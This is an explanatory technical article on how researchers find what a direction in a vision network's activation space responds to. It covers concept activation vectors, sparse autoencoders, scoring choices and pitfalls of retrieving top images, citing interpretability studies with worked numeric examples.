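# Using images to find out what a direction in a vision network's activation space responds to

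## Directions in activation space and how images are scored along them

A vision network is a program that turns an image into an output, such as the class label "zebra", by computing several long lists of numbers in between. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are right, but nobody decides in advance what these numbers stand for. To find out what they respond to, researchers often choose one number, or a weighted sum of many, collect images for which it is large, and look for what the images have in common.

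Two reasonable ways of computing the weighted sum can rank the same photographs in opposite orders, and a sum built to track cars may also track roads.

### Layers, activation vectors and directions

A vision network computes in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. A layer's output is a list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. For an image x, this list is called the activation vector f(x). Many layers end with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron's activation there is either zero (off) or positive (on).

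Much of the work on this subject uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a progression through its layers, from textures and simple patterns, to things like eyes, leaves and water, to content close to the output classes. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons to every overlapping patch of the image. One photograph therefore yields hundreds of activation vectors at a layer, one for each position in a grid, and each vector may hold 512 numbers. The grid of values from a single neuron is called a channel. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and also compute one vector per patch, often with an extra vector that summarizes the whole image.

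A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, the activation space. A direction v in that space is another list of 512 numbers, and the score of an image along v is the dot product of the two lists:

s(x) = v · f(x) = v₁f₁(x) + v₂f₂(x) + … + vₙfₙ(x)

Each entry of v is the weight of one neuron. If one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, the score is the activation of the neuron with weight 1, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction.

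### Why single neurons are not enough

Some neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, explains how to check whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars is detecting some property they share that people overlook. If that property were sleekness, for example, images of snakes and ferrets should also activate the neuron strongly. According to the post, researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did.

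The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that come close. Polysemanticity and superposition are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives three ways in which a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition: the features may be at right angles but not lined up with the neurons, the network may represent them non-linearly, or it may use a compositional code that has no separate features.

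A layer with two neurons shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the network adds (1, 1) to the activation vector when a cat is present and (1, −1) when a car is. The first neuron rises for both, so it is polysemantic. With only two features for two neurons, though, the direction (1, 1) separates them perfectly, scoring 2 for the cat and 0 for the car, and the problem is to find that direction. Now suppose the network adds a third feature whose vector lies in the same plane and is parallel to neither of the first two. No direction can then respond to one of the three features and ignore both of the others. Under this kind of superposition, even the best direction picks up some interference, and an image can score highly because several other features each contribute a little.

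Neurons seem to be interpretable more often than random directions, though earlier findings conflict. Olah and his co-authors report that Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. They also got sensible results from arithmetic on neurons. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction whose optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic. They said they had almost no clue how to select meaningful directions in general.

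### Where directions come from

Neurons and channels require no search, which is one reason so much of the literature starts with them. Finding other directions requires data, and the methods differ in whether a person names the concept beforehand.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that a person defines with example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They run both sets through the network, record the activation vectors at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier defines a flat boundary in activation space, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept's side. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. Replacing the random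 images with dotted and meshed textures gives a relative CAV, which measures whether an image is more striped than dotted or meshed.

A weakness of this recipe is that it yields a CAV for any set of images, even one with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times. For each CAV, they compute the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector raises the network's output for that class, and they keep the concept only if this share differs reliably from one half. Even a good concept gives a somewhat different vector each time because, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out, both the random images and the classifier's training involve chance. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that the CAVs of different concepts can be entangled, that a CAV can depend on where in the image the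 concept appears, and that a CAV in one layer may have no counterpart with the same effect in another.

A simpler method finds the direction without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation vector of the other images from that of the concept images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) compared the two methods in *Probing the Probes* and mostly could not tell the resulting visualisations apart.

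A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without any list of concepts. It is a small second model that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the usual equations for vision models, which in the present notation are:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(f(x) − b))

f̂(x) = W_decᵀz + b

The encoder W_enc turns the activation vector f(x), minus a learned offset b, into a longer list z. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each remaining entry by a learned direction and adds up the results, and training brings this sum, f̂(x), closer to f(x). Each entry of z is an SAE feature, and the corresponding row of W_dec is its direction.

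Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate features that share neurons under superposition. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on a late layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and found one feature for golf balls and another that fired on both churches and petrol pumps. Unlike the images for the cat-and-car neuron, the church and pump images seem to share a property. The pumps were tower-like, and Flovik calls the second feature a tower feature.

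Principal components are computed from the activations alone. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activation vectors of a set of images vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Because there are at most as many components as dimensions, and all are at right angles to each other, they cannot correspond one to one with features in superposition. They are more useful for finding what dominates a layer's activations.

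### Dot product, cosine, or both

The dot product grows when an activation vector points along v, but it also grows when the vector is simply long. The cosine of the angle between the two removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the length of each. For v = (1, 0) and two images with activation vectors (4, 3) and (5, 12), the choice reverses the ranking:

| Activation vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × cosine |
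|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

The second image has more of whatever v stands for, but also far more of something else. The dot product is the natural measure of how strongly an image drives the direction, because later layers also take weighted sums. The cosine is a better guide to which images are mainly about v, so a row of high-cosine images may be easier to interpret. But the cosine ignores strength, so an image with the activation vector (0.04, 0.03) has the same cosine as the one with (4, 3), though it hardly activates the layer.

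Practice varies. Kim and colleagues sort photographs by cosine, and so do Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. For synthesised images the dot product is the normal objective, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which itself departs from the norm by multiplying the dot product by the cosine. In its general form the objective is

(f(x) · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and n sets how much the angle counts. With n = 0 this is the plain dot product, and n = 1 gives the last column of the table, where the order already follows the cosine. There is a trap at n = 1, since squaring the dot product makes it positive even for images that point away from v. Whoever uses the formula has to exclude negative values first.

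The length of v doesn't affect how images are ranked, because doubling v doubles every dot product. The length of a CAV may also be meaningless. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the training images for all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable, which means the classifier's weights can grow without limit, so they kept only the direction.

### Other choices that change the score

Researchers often subtract the average activation vector μ before scoring. This can change how images rank by cosine, but not by dot product, because it subtracts the same constant, v · μ, from every dot product. If μ = (0, 8), the two images from the table have centred vectors (4, −5) and (5, 4). Their cosines are 0.62 and 0.78, so the second image now ranks above the first. An uncentred cosine partly measures what all images have in common. The same problem arises when researchers compare images with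 one another. The MonoSemanticity Score rates an SAE feature by how similar its strongest images are, using vectors from a separate network. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that networks whose vectors crowd around a common direction inflate the score.

Whitening is a stronger correction that rescales activation space so that activations vary equally in all directions. *Activation Atlases* reports that this can improve synthesised images, though the reasons were not fully clear.

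In a convolutional network, the score also needs a rule for combining positions. If one image scores 8, 0, 0, 0 at four positions and another scores 3, 3, 3, 3, the first ranks higher by maximum (8 to 3), but the second ranks higher by average (3 to 2). Taking the maximum therefore tends to find images with one strong instance of something, which may be small, while taking the average tends to find images filled with it, such as textures. Kim and colleagues instead join all positions into one long vector, so v can have a different weight for the same neuron at each position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that this wastes training data and makes accidental correlations more likely. They found that CAVs for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky, and that this was much less common after summing over positions.

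An SAE gives two candidate directions for each feature. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder vector determines whether the feature is active. Training can make the two differ, which helps when features overlap. Suppose the decoder directions of two features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an image contains only the second feature, at strength 5. Its activation vector is (3, 4). The dot product with the first decoder direction is 3, although the first feature is absent. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) gives 0, because it cancels the overlap, and it still gives 1 for the first direction itself. So the encoder is the better choice for finding images in which a feature is active, and the decoder for changing the feature's contribution. Flovik reads features off the encoder and uses the decoder to guide edits to the network's weights. The encoder's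 output also passes through the function σ, which sets it to zero for most images, so those images are tied.

That last point bears on the low end of the ranking. Images with very negative scores can be informative, and Kim and colleagues show the least similar images next to the most similar ones. How much they tell depends on where the direction came from:

- After ReLU a single neuron has no negative values. Its lowest images are all those that leave it at zero, and they need have nothing in common.
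- The negative end of an ordinary CAV is the side of the random images. For a relative CAV it is the side of the rival concepts.
- A principal component has two ends of equal standing, since its sign is arbitrary.
- SAE features usually stop at zero, but Flovik's take both signs, and a negative value there may have a meaning of its own.

### An accurate classifier can still give the wrong direction

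A classifier that cannot tell pictures of horses from other pictures has not found a direction for horses. But high accuracy on new images does not prove that the CAV stands for its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they trained a classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

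They then built a direction that should have been wrong. They ran the horse classifier on more images without horses, collected those it mistook for horses, and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier, which was therefore trained without any horses. Classifiers trained this way were still right 74% of the time on average on real test images, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which occur in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

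The cosine is weaker evidence because the second classifier was trained on the first one's errors, so some similarity is expected. Some of the misclassified images may also share real parts with the object, as a lorry shares wheels with a car, and the study counts any cue as spurious if it predicts the object without being necessary to it. The accuracy is harder to dismiss, because training without any positive examples of the object still achieved 24 of the 31 points by which an ordinary classifier beats guessing.

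A second test put the objects in front of random backgrounds. The accuracy of the standard classifiers fell from 83% to 55%. Directions trained to match the objects' outlines fell only from 63% to 59%, which suggests that the odd look of the altered images doesn't explain the standard classifiers' whole drop. But the outline-trained directions were less accurate to begin with, so no method did well on both kinds of images. Summing over positions raised the standard classifiers' accuracy slightly, to 85% on normal images and 57% on altered ones.

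None of this makes CAVs worthless. Steps along the "dog" direction raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly half the time for most other classes. The fairer reading is that a CAV is often a mixture of its concept and the concept's usual surroundings. Optimised images for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road, and these faded when the researchers removed the component that the CAV shared with its false-positive twin:

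v_cured = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp

Here v is the ordinary CAV and v_fp is the one trained on mistakes, both of length 1. Ranked photographs exposed the problem less well, probably because most photographs of cars also show a road, and a viewer who expects to see cars will see them. The experiments covered objects in one network, mostly at one layer, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

### When a few huge values dominate the activations

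A different concern with SAE features is that some networks produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few neurons at a few positions. These can dominate the rest of the layer's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the consequences in language models, where the first principal component can account for up to 99.9% of the variance.

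Researchers ranked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how much worse the language model's predictions became when a feature was set to zero. They then trained more SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and looked for matching features, defined as those whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

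The cause is how most of these SAEs limit the number of active features. The TopK method keeps the k largest entries of z and does not penalize their size. One feature pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it, but so can a group of features that point partly along it and whose other components cancel, and each training run finds a different group. Setting one member to zero breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so that member ranks as important. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the entries, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in GPT-2 rose from 6% to 95%. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards had a similar effect in every model with the problem.

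It isn't known whether the importance ranking goes wrong in the same way in vision models. Delisle and Tan tested one, DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, but they measured only how well the SAE reconstructed the activations and how many features recurred between runs. The distortion was clear in the reconstruction results. PC1 held 96% of the variance in the patch vectors, and the SAE left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside PC1. Removing PC1 helped much less than in language models. It reduced the 34% to 33%, and the share of all features that recurred fell from 29% to 17%. The test used only 512 training images. Changing the network itself did improve reconstruction. In versions with registers, extra vectors that take over the internal bookkeeping, PC1 held about 4% of the variance and the gap between the two unexplained shares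 almost closed.

A dominant PC1 affects image scores even without an SAE. In the version of DINOv2 that Delisle and Tan used, patch vectors have 768 entries. If the variance outside PC1 is spread evenly over the remaining dimensions, PC1 still accounts for about 99% of the variation in the dot product with a direction at 84 degrees to it, which is close to a right angle. The highest-scoring patches would be much the same for many different directions, so we would learn little about any one direction from them. It is therefore worth checking PC1's share of the variance before looking at any pictures.

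Once the direction and the score are chosen, a researcher can obtain images in four ways. Retrieval ranks an existing collection of photographs by score and shows some of those near the top. Optimisation from noise starts with random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the score. Sampling from a generative model uses a network trained on photographs to produce new images, steering them towards high scores. A researcher can also alter a real photograph to raise its score while keeping it close to the original.

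## Retrieving natural images along the direction

Retrieval is the simplest way to get images for a direction because it needs only one run of the network for each photograph in the collection. The top-ranked images are real photographs, so their content was not invented by an optimiser. But a viewer sees perhaps nine images out of tens of thousands, and many of the errors described below happen because the viewer doesn't see the rest.

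### Choosing the collection

Ranking images by their activation along a direction always produces a top image, even if the collection contains nothing the direction responds to. If a direction responds to sea anemones and the collection has none, the top image may be a red mop, and the ranking won't show that anemones are missing. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) described a similar limit in *Network Dissection*, where they automatically matched neurons to human labels in Broden, an image collection with 1,197 labelled concepts from colours to scenes. They warned that a neuron would score badly if its concept was absent from Broden, however clear the concept was to people.

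A quick check is to compare the collection's top scores with those of the network's training images. If the best photograph in the collection scores only half as high as training images do, the collection probably lacks whatever the direction responds to most strongly. The collection's mix of subjects also affects which images are retrieved. ImageNet's thousand classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, so a direction that responds to fur in general will tend to return dogs.

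SAE features carry a further risk because they also depend on the images used to train the SAE. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on vectors from CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. The training images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which hold small pictures of many subjects, and CUB-200, which holds pictures of birds. The share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct was about 0.21 for CIFAR-100, 0.44 for Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 for CUB-200. Anything above 1 is worse than replacing every vector with the average. The SAE may have reconstructed the bird images so poorly because CUB-200 is much smaller than the other two collections.

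Such an SAE will still rank bird photographs on every feature, but the rankings may mean little. When Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified the active features of each image, CLIP's accuracy rose by 3.56 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 2.95 on the birds. The unexplained share can be computed without labels, so it makes sense to check it on the chosen collection before ranking the images.

### Marking the region and removing duplicates

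If an image's score is the maximum over positions, the researcher can crop the photograph to the receptive field of the highest-scoring position, which is the patch of pixels that can influence it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) crops to the effective receptive field, the part of that patch with a substantial influence. In early layers this part is small, and a viewer shown the whole photograph would have to guess which part produced the score. In late layers the crop removes much less.

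A crop can also remove the part of the image that caused the high score. In a vision transformer, each patch's vector takes in information from all the other patches, so a high score at one patch may depend on something at the far side of the picture. An overlay is safer in this case because it keeps the whole photograph and colours the high-scoring positions. To make overlays for each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions in the collection exceed, enlarged the grid of activations to the size of the image, and marked every region above that level. The pixels responsible for a high score may still lie outside the marked regions.

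The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Image collections from the web often contain the same photograph at two sizes, or several frames from one burst, and each such group should count as one piece of evidence. It is enough to keep only the highest-scoring image in each group, provided that the filter groups only nearly identical pictures. A filter that also removes distinct photos of similar subjects, such as photos of different dogs, changes the proportions of subjects that the later steps are meant to measure.

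### What the top nine leave out

In an invented example, a feature is active for 500 of 50,000 photographs, 300 of dogs and 200 of cars. The dogs' scores follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the cars' scores follow one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

The nine highest-scoring images are all dogs, although 40% of the activating images are cars. The ninth dog scores about 4.9, and a car would have to score almost seven standard deviations above the average car to displace it. The best car scores about 2.9, and roughly 165 dogs score higher, so even a list of the top 100 images would contain no cars.

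Sampling from lower score bands brings the cars out. Sorting the 500 activating images by score and cutting the list into five equal bands gives, on average:

| Rank among activating images | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 97 | 3 |
| 201–300 | 62 | 38 |
| 301–400 | 25 | 75 |
| 401–500 | 16 | 84 |

Three random images from each band will almost certainly include some cars, and will also show that the cars score lower than the dogs. Nine random images from the whole 500 would miss the cars only about 1% of the time, but would show nothing about strength unless each image came with its score.

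The bands have to divide only the images that activate the feature. If 500 of 50,000 photographs activate it and a researcher splits all 50,000 into fifths by activation, the top fifth will contain those 500 and another 9,500 that leave the feature at zero. Nine images drawn at random from that fifth will include, on average, fewer than one that activates the feature.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that weaker responses matter a great deal. They found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. In the invented feature, for example, the top nine dogs contribute about 4% of the summed score over all images, and the cars contribute 25%. The summed score is only a rough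 stand-in for causal effect, because later layers may respond differently to strong and weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which here would mean a large weight on dogs and a smaller one on cars. Some weak responses may still mean nothing, because under superposition an image can get a modest score from interference, and later layers may ignore it.

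### The lowest end of the ranking

If a direction's scores can go below zero, the images with the most negative scores seem like natural candidates for its "opposite". For a single neuron, this works only if the researcher takes the score before ReLU.

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people who have seen a direction's top-scoring images can also identify the image that scores lowest. They took 15 directions from each of three layers of InceptionV1 (early, middle and late) and recruited 48 participants. In each trial, a participant saw six top-scoring images for a direction and then nine new images: the highest-scoring image in the collection, the lowest-scoring one, and seven distractors with moderate scores. The participant picked the highest first and then the lowest. Participants were good at finding the highest-scoring image in all three layers, but they were significantly better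 at finding the lowest-scoring image in the early layer than in the other two.

In the first layer, the images with the lowest activations are roughly the top ones with colours reversed, such as black above orange where the top images have orange above black. In late layers, the pairing looked arbitrary to Hamblin and colleagues. They also give a reason not to expect opposites there. ReLU discards the size of a negative value, so training only needs to keep a neuron from going positive, not make it strongly negative for any particular kind of image.

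Low-scoring images are useful as contrast. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns SAE features in vision, pairs each top image and its overlay with a low-activating image and prompts for the property that distinguishes them. A patch of blank sky makes a poor contrast image because it scores near zero on almost every direction and so rules out few explanations. To avoid this problem, Hamblin and colleagues chose distractors with moderate scores on the direction but strong activation in the layer as a whole, so that the distractors also contained clear objects.

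### Grouping the images into facets

A clustering algorithm can sort the activating images into groups of similar images, so the viewer doesn't have to spot the facets in a long list. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune grouped photographs this way, using 15 validation photographs for each facet. For neurons in the output layer, each of which stands for a class such as "restaurant" or "ostrich", the facets were different views of that class. Neurons in the two layers before it tended to respond to a variety of concepts, and according to the paper, little was known about their precise function.

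The result depends on which vector represents each image. Activation vectors from the layer under study group photographs by everything that layer represents, including much that has no bearing on the score. Vectors from a separate network group them by general appearance. Hamblin and colleagues instead grouped images by the reason for their score. For each neuron in the layer before, they multiplied its activation by the rate at which the score changes with it:

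S(x) = ∇ₕ s(x) ⊙ h(x)

Here h(x) is the earlier layer's activation vector, ∇ₕ s(x) lists the rates of change, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry to give the attribution vector. Two photographs of dogs can have quite different attribution vectors if the ears drive the score in the first and the fur drives it in the second. Hamblin and colleagues mapped a single direction by computing attribution vectors for 100,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping the 10,000 with the longest vectors, and laying these out in two dimensions so that images with similar vectors were close together.

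Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user asks for, even when the images vary smoothly and have no natural divisions. Reporting each group's size and range of scores helps a reader judge the grouping. For the invented feature, "300 dogs averaging 3 and 200 cars averaging 1.5" is more informative than a grid of pictures. The clustering has to cover all 500 images to produce this summary, because clustering only the top 100 will return varieties of dog.

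### Choosing images by relevance to the output

The methods described so far choose images by their score. But a direction can have a high score on an image without affecting the network's output. Someone who wants to know what the network uses the direction for may prefer images where it does affect the output.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, select images in this way. Their starting point is layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that takes the network's output for one class, say "dog", and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share for what it contributed. In the simplest version of the rule, neuron j receives from neuron k in the next layer

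R_{j←k} = (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and Rₖ is the relevance that k has already received. Adding up the shares from all neurons k gives the relevance of j. Continuing down to the pixels produces a heatmap, but one that mixes the contributions of every channel.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) produces a heatmap of where in an image a single channel contributed to the network's answer. At the layer of interest, it keeps only that channel's relevance and passes it back to the pixels. A companion method, Relevance Maximization, ranks a collection of images by the channel's relevance instead of its activation, and shows the top images with everything masked except the parts that mattered.

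Ranking images by a channel's activation can give a different order from ranking them by its relevance to an output. In a small invented network, a fur channel feeds a later neuron with weight 1, and a wheel channel feeds it with weight −1. The neuron applies a ReLU and passes the result to the "dog" output. A photograph of a car with sheepskin seat covers activates the fur channel at 10 and the wheel channel at 12. The weighted sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the fur channel gets no relevance. A photograph of a dog activates the fur channel at 4 and the wheel channel at 0, so 4 reaches the output and the fur channel gets all the relevance. The car therefore ranks above the dog by activation but below it by relevance.

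Achtibat and colleagues applied the method to a channel in a late layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network. For the class "dog", the twelve most relevant image segments showed fur. In another example, an ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, highlighted the bird's head but didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. CRP separated the contributions of channels that the researchers labelled "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and the dotted texture contributed most. They describe these labels as their own subjective reading of the images, so the interpretation still depends partly on the viewer.

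A ranking by relevance is also specific to one output. The same channel can have one set of images for "dog" and another for "cat". These sets help show how the network uses the channel, but they don't give a single account of what it responds to. Networks without class outputs also have no obvious quantity to pass back. The score remains the right basis for finding out what a direction responds to.

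Chatzoudis and colleagues make the related point that the SAE features that matter for reconstructing an activation vector may not matter for the task. As evidence, they amplified all of an image's active features equally, which raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.12 points, and then favoured the features typical of similar images with the right label, which raised it by 21.44 points. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second method used true labels, and steering CLIP with the same labels but no SAE raised accuracy by 20.16 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the labels.

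### Coherent images for random directions

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues raised a doubt about the whole procedure. They ranked images of handwritten digits by the activation of single neurons and found that the top images had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom. When they ranked the images along random directions instead, the top images also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. On this basis they claimed that random directions are as meaningful as neurons.

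Part of the explanation may be that people are very good at finding a theme in unrelated things. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) makes this point and cites an experiment in which people found themes in random lists of words. In the digit experiment, some descriptions of both neurons and random directions gave a choice of two properties, which made them easy to satisfy.

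Bau and colleagues took the viewer out of the comparison. They used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene. For each of its 256 neurons they marked the regions of strong activation in every Broden image, as described above, and compared them with the regions that people had labelled with each concept. The measure was intersection over union:

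IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

They summed the intersection and union areas over the whole collection, then divided the first total by the second to get the IoU. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and the layer's result was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

They then applied a random rotation Q to the activation vectors. Each entry of Qf(x) is the image's score along one of 256 random directions, which are at right angles to one another. The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers f(x). The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as neurons. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle.

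Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet and found a clear drop in both, as reported in their longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. When they retrained the later layers on rotated vectors, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for unrotated vectors, so the network can work with either.

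The same work explains how Szegedy and colleagues could have made their observation. For some concepts, such as heads, the top image patches of the best random direction looked highly consistent, yet its IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best neuron's. A direction's top few images can therefore show the same concept even when the direction detects that concept poorly across the collection.

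The 80% figure needs some care, partly because the threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share less than 8% of their area. The result counts different concepts, so it would also fall if many random directions detected the same few. The result also doesn't show that neurons are the best directions available. Zhou and colleagues found significantly fewer detectors in a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, and suspected that it lets a network rotate its own representation. Random rotations also don't test directions that somebody has deliberately looked for, such as CAVs and SAE features. But they do undermine the use of a coherent row of top images as proof that a direction is special.

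### When the meaning changes with the collection

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a direction that seemed to have a different meaning in each collection they searched. BERT is a language model, so they ranked sentences rather than images, but the retrieval procedure was the same. For one neuron in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

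To see how common this was, they used four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing whether each set held top sentences or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

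The patterns were mostly real, in that random draws seldom produced them, but they didn't show what the neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace them to two properties of BERT's activation space. First, the four collections occupy separate regions of the space, so the highest-scoring sentences in each collection come from a different region. Second, nearby sentences tend to be similar, so the top ten resemble one another because they are neighbours, whatever the direction represents.

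A test that uses the whole range of scores was better at separating consistent meanings from those specific to one collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection's sentences into five bands by score and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% did, where chance would produce almost none. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most of the trends were specific to particular collections.

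Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the illusion in BERT and left images to future work. The influence of outliers, one contributing factor, may be weaker in vision. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest took up 48% of all the top places, so the same odd sentences kept turning up for different neurons. Hamblin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the top images of 20 random neurons in each of several layers of InceptionV1. But removing the outlying sentences did not eliminate the illusion in BERT, so vision networks could still have it without such outliers.

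The rest of the mechanism could easily apply to photographs. If someone studied the dog-and-car feature with a collection of street scenes that had no dogs in them, the top nine images would all be cars. Their low scores would be a clue, at about 2.4 to 2.9, whereas dogs in the full collection score 4.9 and above. Printing the scores beside the images, on the same scale for every collection, would reveal the gap, but it isn't a complete safeguard. In BERT, the top-ten scores from two different collections overlapped in range 38% of the time, so sentences with different themes could score equally high.

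The study also suggests an easy control: mix in top images for random directions and random draws from the collection, without telling the viewer which is which. If the viewer finds themes in the random directions as often as in the one under study, the themes are no evidence that this direction is more meaningful than a random one.

### Middling scores that hide a cancellation

An image can score near zero because it contains nothing that affects the score, as a photograph of a blank wall might, or because one thing in it raises the score strongly and another lowers it just as strongly. Hamblin and colleagues call images of the second kind maximally tense. The highest-scoring images, the lowest-scoring images and random samples from the middle are all likely to miss them.

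Their example is a neuron for bananas. A duck's bill has much the same colour and curve as a banana, so a good banana neuron needs some way of not responding to bills. Negative weights from neurons that respond to ducks would prevent this response, and their effect is visible only in images that would otherwise have activated the banana neuron.

To find such images, Hamblin and colleagues add up the positive entries of the attribution vector S(x) to get the excitation E⁺, and add up the absolute values of the negative entries to get the inhibition E⁻. The score is then approximately E⁺ − E⁻. It might be 0 − 0 for the blank wall and 6 − 6 for the duck's bill. From the images with scores just below zero, they choose those with the largest E⁺ + E⁻. The approximation was very close for most layers of the networks they tested, but it failed when they traced the score all the way back to the pixels,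 and it was much worse in networks with batch normalisation.

The method returned two kinds of image for an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to curves in one orientation. Some images were easy to understand because they had a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and a curve in an opposing orientation in another. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, so a heatmap could not show what caused each. For these images, Hamblin and colleagues optimise images towards the excitatory and inhibitory parts separately.

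In deep layers, superposition is a serious competing explanation for the method's results. An image unrelated to a direction can still excite it through interference, and the network may have learned negative weights only to cancel that interference. Hamblin and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, the network does this exactly, and each input affects only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

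Something similar seems to happen in the deeper layers of InceptionV1, where the images with large attributions were often the same for many neurons, although the neurons' top images hardly overlapped. Images of dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles were each among the 100 with the largest attributions for at least 15 of the 20 directions sampled. An image with large attributions for nearly every direction in a layer is little help in working out what any one of them responds to, so it makes sense to discard such images before interpreting the rest.

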